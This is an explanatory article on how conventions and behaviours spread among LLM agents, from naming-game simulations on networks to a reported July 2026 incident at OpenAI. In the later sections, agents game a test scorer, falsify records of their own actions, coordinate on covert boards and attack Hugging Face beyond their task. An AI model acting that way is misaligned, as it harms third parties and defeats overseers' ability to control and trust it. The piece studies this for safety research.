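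Fewer than 10% of two-step routes had a smaller total than the direct change, which is fewer than if the same values had been assigned to the pairs at random. Words mostly fell into an order of strength, so a word that was hard to replace directly was also hard to replace in stages. The few routes with smaller totals passed through a small set of gateway words. A direct test is therefore a fair guide to resistance for most pairs of conventions, but it can badly overstate the resistance of a few.

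In many cases, an available third word lowered the critical mass even when nobody promoted it, most of all for the changes that were hardest with two words. In other cases it raised the critical mass. Timing had a smaller effect. In a population of Qwen agents, a committed group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third word and then switching to the word it wanted adopted. Without this tactic, the group would have needed to be 17%. If it switched too late, the population settled on the third word.

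### Where the committed agents sit

All these populations were fully mixed, apart from chance. Real agents usually have a limited set of neighbours, and Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured what that changes. They took the stored response tables for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with a memory of five meetings and 11 pairs of words such as "he" and "she". They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network:

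- a fully connected network, which is the fully mixed case;
- an unequal network, where most agents have few neighbours and a few have up to 100 (mean degree 8.6 with 10,000 agents);
- a nearly equal network with a mean degree of 4.8;
- a network where every agent has exactly four neighbours.

The tests with committed agents used 10,000 agents. The ordinary agents began with memories filled with records of agreement on one word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that overturned that word in at least half of 200 runs.

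On the two networks with unequal degrees, they placed the committed agents at the best-connected positions, at the least-connected positions, or at random. The last column of the table gives the committed agents' share of all link ends, calculated from the degrees in these networks. Each link has one end at each of the two agents it connects, so an agent with ten neighbours holds ten link ends.

| Network | Position of committed agents | Median critical mass | Share of link ends |
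|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Unequal | random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Unequal | low-degree agents | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Nearly equal | hubs | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Nearly equal | random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Nearly equal | low-degree agents | 15.4% | about 13% |

In every condition that Passaro and colleagues tested, placing committed agents at hubs required no more of them than placing them at random, and random placement required no more than placing them at low-degree nodes. On the unequal network, 260 committed agents placed at hubs were as effective as 1,600 placed at random.

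The last column suggests why. At each step of the simulation, two agents joined by a randomly chosen link meet, so an agent's chance of meeting a committed partner depends on how many links committed agents have, not on how many of them there are. Hackett's approximation for hub seeds in Watts's model, which multiplies the seed size by the ratio of mean degrees, has the same form. The three shares of link ends match less closely for single word pairs. For "wife" and "husband" in QwQ populations, they are about 29%, 22% and 19%.

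The medians also don't show the extreme cases. Llama populations abandoned two of the words even with no committed agents, while 27 combinations of word, model, network and placement required at least 95% of agents to be committed.

Because hubs take part in more meetings than low-degree agents, they usually settle on a convention slightly earlier, and a convention is also easiest to overturn from their positions. An orchestrator whose workers exchange messages only with it is the extreme case, because it holds half of all link ends.

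### Networks compared with fully mixed populations

The next table gives the median critical mass for committed agents placed at random.

| Model | Convention under attack | Four neighbours each | Nearly equal | Unequal | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
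| Phi-4 | weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

In five of the eight rows, the critical mass rises steadily from the sparsest network to the fully mixed population. For weak conventions in QwQ populations, the critical mass is more than three times as large in the fully mixed population as among agents with four neighbours. A developer who tested such agents in a fully mixed population and then deployed them on a sparse network would greatly overestimate how many committed agents the convention could withstand.

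The other three rows don't follow this pattern. For QwQ's strong conventions, the networks differ, but not in a consistent order. For Llama's strong conventions, the order is reversed, so the fully mixed test would underestimate their robustness. For Llama's weak conventions, the network makes no significant difference, since a handful of committed agents is often enough to tip them on any network.

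The comparison leaves out the effect of position, which a fully mixed test can't measure because every agent in it has the same number of links. On the unequal network, the median for strong and weak conventions together was 16% with random placement but under 3% with placement at the hubs. A test that doesn't account for position could therefore be wrong by a factor of six, even if its network had the right density.

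Sparse networks are easier to tip, probably because agents meet the same neighbours repeatedly. According to the theory that Passaro and colleagues set out, a network where everyone has four neighbours would behave like a fully mixed population if the links were reshuffled before every meeting. When the links are fixed, some agents by chance have more committed neighbours than others. At a committed share of 12.8%, about 8% of agents in such a network have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours. On average, at least half of their meetings are with someone who never gives way, compared with about one in eight in a fully mixed population. Once they convert, they add to the pressure on their other neighbours.

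Fixed neighbours can also protect a convention, because a small group that agrees keeps confirming its own choice. This may be the larger effect for Llama's strong conventions, but the simulations don't separate the two effects.

### Does density protect?

In Watts's model, a global cascade from a single seed is impossible if the network has enough links. Density had a weaker effect among the simulated AI agents. For most of the language models, more links only raised the critical mass, the committed share needed to tip the population. Even in fully mixed populations of GPT-4o agents, a committed minority of 10 to 17% was typically enough. Earlier work on the ordinary naming game had also found that more links raise the critical mass, and *The Effects of Communication Burstiness on Consensus Formation and Tipping Points* (2016) likewise reports that a lower mean degree lowers it.

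The same links also made conventions form faster. For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, fully mixed populations agreed fastest and networks with four neighbours per agent agreed slowest, taking up to 12 times as long. Most of the delay disappeared at moderate density. With 16 neighbours per agent, QwQ populations took at most 1.8 times as long as fully mixed ones on any word pair. If a bad convention spreads first, a dense network therefore leaves less time to notice it and makes it harder to dislodge.

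Sparse links sometimes changed the outcome. Fully mixed Llama populations of 1,000 or more never settled on either "young" or "old", but they always settled on one when each agent had four fixed neighbours. GPT-4o populations settled on "she" when fully mixed, but usually on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

Baumann and Starnini's measurements show the opposite effect of density, but the two results needn't conflict. Their agents read a count of all the neighbours that had shared a post, while an agent in the naming game meets one neighbour at a time and remembers five meetings, whether it has four neighbours or 9,999. Passaro and colleagues assume that the network doesn't change how an agent responds, so their results fit agents that exchange messages in pairs better than agents that read a crowded board.

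### Two words, five memories and older models

Passaro and colleagues gave their agents two words to choose from. The indirect routes described above need at least three, so their tests could miss weaknesses in a network. Nobody has yet measured the critical mass for indirect routes on a network.

Memory may matter even more. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their players, the critical mass rises with memory length, though it stays well below 50% even for memories of more than 100 meetings. Many deployed agents can read records far longer than five meetings, so they may be harder to tip, but agents that start each session with an empty memory might be easier.

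The four models in the network simulations date from 2024 and early 2025, and Llama's exceptions show how much the results can depend on the model. Each population ran on a single model. Flint and colleagues point out that adding new models to a population could change its critical masses and create new weaknesses.

The committed agents in all these experiments also only repeated a word, and neither word was better than the other for the agents that used it. Overturning a convention that has real advantages, or that an agent's instructions require, would presumably take more committed agents.

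## July 2026: a behaviour that spread among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although many of them had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. The agents in the naming game, by contrast, had little at stake and no instructions to break. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the behaviour spread. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

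They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI did not pay them but could redact non-public information. There was far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to other AI agents, and they expect that some of those agents' errors remain.

### From 8 to 13 July

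OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into as specified. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service they all used.

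The first message board was active by 17:00 UTC on 8 July. Later that evening another agent, unaware of that board, opened a second one by asking for ideas about its impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, and about 1,200 agents had taken part by the end of 13 July. The first board was used far less.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers, but they spent the following days looking for ways around the check they expected.

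On 9 July, the agent that had opened the board suggested that data held by Hugging Face might help and asked whether anyone had login credentials. Another agent found some credentials on 10 July, but attempts to reach private datasets mostly failed. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced this and posted its result, and hundreds of agents then left other work to join the attack.

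When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined, though some perhaps only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all, so roughly 200 came from outside that group. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

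Whether this counts as a global cascade depends on which agents the network includes. The attack reached about 58% of the agents that ever used the board, but no more than about 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

### A network with no links on paper

Under OpenAI's plan, every agent had a degree of zero, so nothing could spread between them. But the shared service linked them all because it did not keep their activity separate, and some agents noticed traces of others before any had deliberately left a message. A list of everything each agent could write to, and which other agents could read it, would have shown these links, which were missing from a diagram of the intended connections.

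On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased an older board, but agents had built two new boards by the night of 8 July. OpenAI says its agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. The models in earlier sections treat the links between agents as given, but here the agents repeatedly made the links themselves by building boards.

The board also linked agents that never ran at the same time. The agent that opened it was running out of budget by 9 July and passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more budget left. Other agents arranged for messages to appear after their own runs had ended. Such influence goes only from earlier agents to later ones, and an agent's neighbours can include agents that have stopped.

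If every agent had read everything on the board, each would have had about 1,199 neighbours. That is unlikely, since the board carried nearly 60 messages and files per agent in five days, and its list of entries grew so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes. The actual number of neighbours probably fell well below 1,199 and varied widely between agents. Without that number, nobody can work out what fraction of an agent's neighbours had already joined the attack when that agent joined.

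### How far different behaviours spread

The attack was one of several behaviours that spread on the board.

| Behaviour | Agents that took it up |
|---|---|
| Posting on the main board | 53 in three hours, about 1,200 by 13 July |
| Attacking Hugging Face | about 700, mostly on 11 July |
| Falsifying the record of their own actions | at least 30 by the end of 9 July, at least 96 by 13 July |
| Signing messages to prove who wrote them | 19, in under two and a half hours on 13 July |

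About 7% of the transcripts come from agents that falsified records, although at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in some kind of tampering. Wijk and colleagues think both figures are somewhat low. Risk is one likely reason for the gap. A failed test could end an agent's run, and seven agents stopped within one five-minute period, apparently after experimenting on themselves. The technique also could not help agents that had already seen the answer, because it altered only what came afterwards. Joining the attack mostly just took up an agent's time.

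That contrast fits Centola and Macy's argument that people want to see more others do something risky before they do it themselves. A simpler explanation is that ease of copying may have mattered more than the number of agents already using the technique. At least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent whose version spread, but none of the three appears to have published code that others could run, as the fourth did.

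The same doubt applies to the second agent that reproduced the Hugging Face result. The reproduction may have made the claim credible by providing independent evidence, or it may just have given the other agents something they could use immediately. Distinguishing these explanations would require agents that had read the first announcement but not the reproduction.

In Watts's dense networks, cascades are either tiny or nearly total. On the board, behaviours spread to 19, about 100 and about 700 agents, and joint projects involved dozens or hundreds. This looks more like one network in which each behaviour has its own threshold, as Banerjee and Moghaddas found for claims.

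### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
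| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents cited usefulness, and a quarter cited something like an instruction. The categories don't include other agents' participation as a reason, though it appears in individual transcripts. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail.

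An agent that joins an attack because it looks useful can still be part of a cascade, just as Granovetter's rioters are when they weigh the benefits and drawbacks of joining. Most agents learned from the board that the attack worked, and the board was often where they got the idea that it might help. That idea had little support, because many agents could not clearly explain how they would learn about the scorer from Hugging Face. When one coordinator sent others to look for a connection between the company's systems and their tasks, they found none. Hundreds of agents could have picked up this vague hope from one another, but copies of one model could also have arrived at it separately.

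OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw, but the agents may have treated messages on the board as further instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour.

Objections could change what agents did when they were posted. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In another case an agent treated silence as consent, announcing a risky step, allowing about 40 seconds for a veto and then going ahead. At least one agent refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious, but it wrote this in its reasoning, which the other agents could not read. If most doubts stayed in private reasoning, agents on the board saw many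 participants and hardly any refusals, however many had hesitated.

### Coordinators

The agent that inherited the founder's notes became the board's main organiser on 9 July. It sent about 20% of all assignments that day and about 5% by 11 July, when others had become more active. Agents often passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

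Recruitment mattered most for acts that required an agent to sacrifice something. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in.

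The evidence that coordinators drove the attack is weaker. The organiser was not one of the attack's main leaders. One agent became a leader by being the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, but it did this at about 16:00, long after the busiest hour for joining. Early that morning another agent had posted an alert and set up a place on the board for the work, but an alert to everyone is closer to advertising than to recruitment. Although more than 15% of the organiser's assignments concerned falsifying records, few agents ended up doing so.

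### The same model at the same dead end

Almost all the agents ran on the same model, and many faced tasks they could not solve. They had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion about the scorer. Agents with this much in common may do the same thing at the same time without influencing one another.

There is good evidence that this happened on a small scale. On 9 July two agents created mailboxes, about five hours apart, where others could leave them messages. Nobody used the first mailbox, and the second agent apparently hadn't seen it. Someone who had only the creation times would probably have concluded that the second agent copied the first. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came roughly eight hours after the second mailbox, when an agent looked at somebody's mailbox and made its own minutes later.

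An agent can also mistake spread for independent discovery. The message from the board's founder seems to have prompted most of the replies, but when they began to arrive, the founder reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

The timing of the attack is evidence against a shared cause acting alone. Agents on the board had known for nearly two days that Hugging Face might hold something useful, and about a fifth of them were already involved, in a count that included searches for credentials. That share rose to over 90% within hours of the result being posted. The model, the tasks and the paper were the same throughout, so they don't by themselves explain why the rise came that morning.

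New batches of agents don't explain it either, although they complicate the counts. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and those that found the board during the attack joined very quickly, so the number of participants would have risen even if no agent had changed its mind. But the 533 agents were already there, and most of them dropped other work. The launches explain more of the board's growth. The first 53 agents arrived within three hours, only 23 more came in the next three, and many of the rest came with the later batches.

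The timing is still compatible with all the agents having read a single announcement, which would be a simpler explanation than a cascade. If they were responding to the result itself, it might have made no difference that others had joined.

### Why records alone can't separate influence from similarity

Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, asked why someone might jump off a bridge after a friend does. The friend's example may have persuaded them, the two may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. In each case one jump predicts the other. Shalizi and Thomas showed that if an unrecorded trait affects both who is linked to whom and how they behave, observing the network over time can't in general separate influence from similarity.

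Agents differed in whether they found the board, and the reasons probably also affected their willingness to attack, even though nobody on the board chose friends. Suppose that half of all agents have impossible tasks, and that 60% of these would attack Hugging Face whatever they read, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose also that 90% of the agents with impossible tasks find the board, compared with 10% of the others. About 55% of the agents on the board then attack, compared with about 11% of those off it, even though the board has no influence in this example.

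Anyone who knew which tasks were impossible could remove the difference by comparing agents with similar tasks. Part of the difference would remain if agents also differed in a trait that nobody recorded, such as how persistently they search for a way round a problem. Unrecorded traits are less of a problem with AI agents than with people, because copies of one model differ mainly in their instructions, task, budget, starting time, what they have read and chance. A developer can record all of these except chance.

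### Data that could decide

The explanations predict different things about individual agents.

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Same model, same impossible tasks | agents that never read the board attack at a similar rate |
| Recruitment | agents join soon after a message addressed to them, and seldom without one |
| New batches | participants increase, but the share of agents joining after they read about the attack doesn't |
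| One announcement | agents join after reading the result, however many participants they have seen |
| Cascade | among agents that have read the result, those that have seen more participants are more likely to join |

Filling in the first row requires agents that had no contact with the board, and the data contain few, if any. OpenAI selected 1,196 of the transcripts because they mentioned the board. The other hundred or so were found only by an earlier search for signs of the intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues do not say how many of those agents had used the board. A random sample from the tens of thousands of other agents would show how often agents attacked without contact with the board.

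The last two rows are the hardest to separate, because agents that read the board later saw more participants but also better tools and more detailed instructions. The best comparisons would be between agents that read the board at the same time but happened to open different posts. Some agents also had identical tasks. If two of these ran on the same model with similar budgets, and one found the board hours before the other, the difference in when they joined would be some evidence of the board's influence.

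Wijk and colleagues reconstructed part of this record. They worked out when each agent first read the board, first posted and first joined the attack. These times were usually accurate to within a minute, but could be hours out where an agent's transcript contained few clues. They also built a database of who wrote and who read important messages, but they counted a message as read only if the reader responded to it substantially. An estimate of the adoption probability f(m,k) also needs the messages that agents read and ignored, because leaving them out would make the agents look easier to persuade than they were.

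An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A developer could restart many copies of an agent from the same saved point and change only what the board contained. Some copies would see only the first announcement, others would also see the reproduction, and others would see 10 or 100 agents taking part. The test would have to run in a closed environment with an imitation of Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not have done this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, and 122 of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for mentioning the board came from it.
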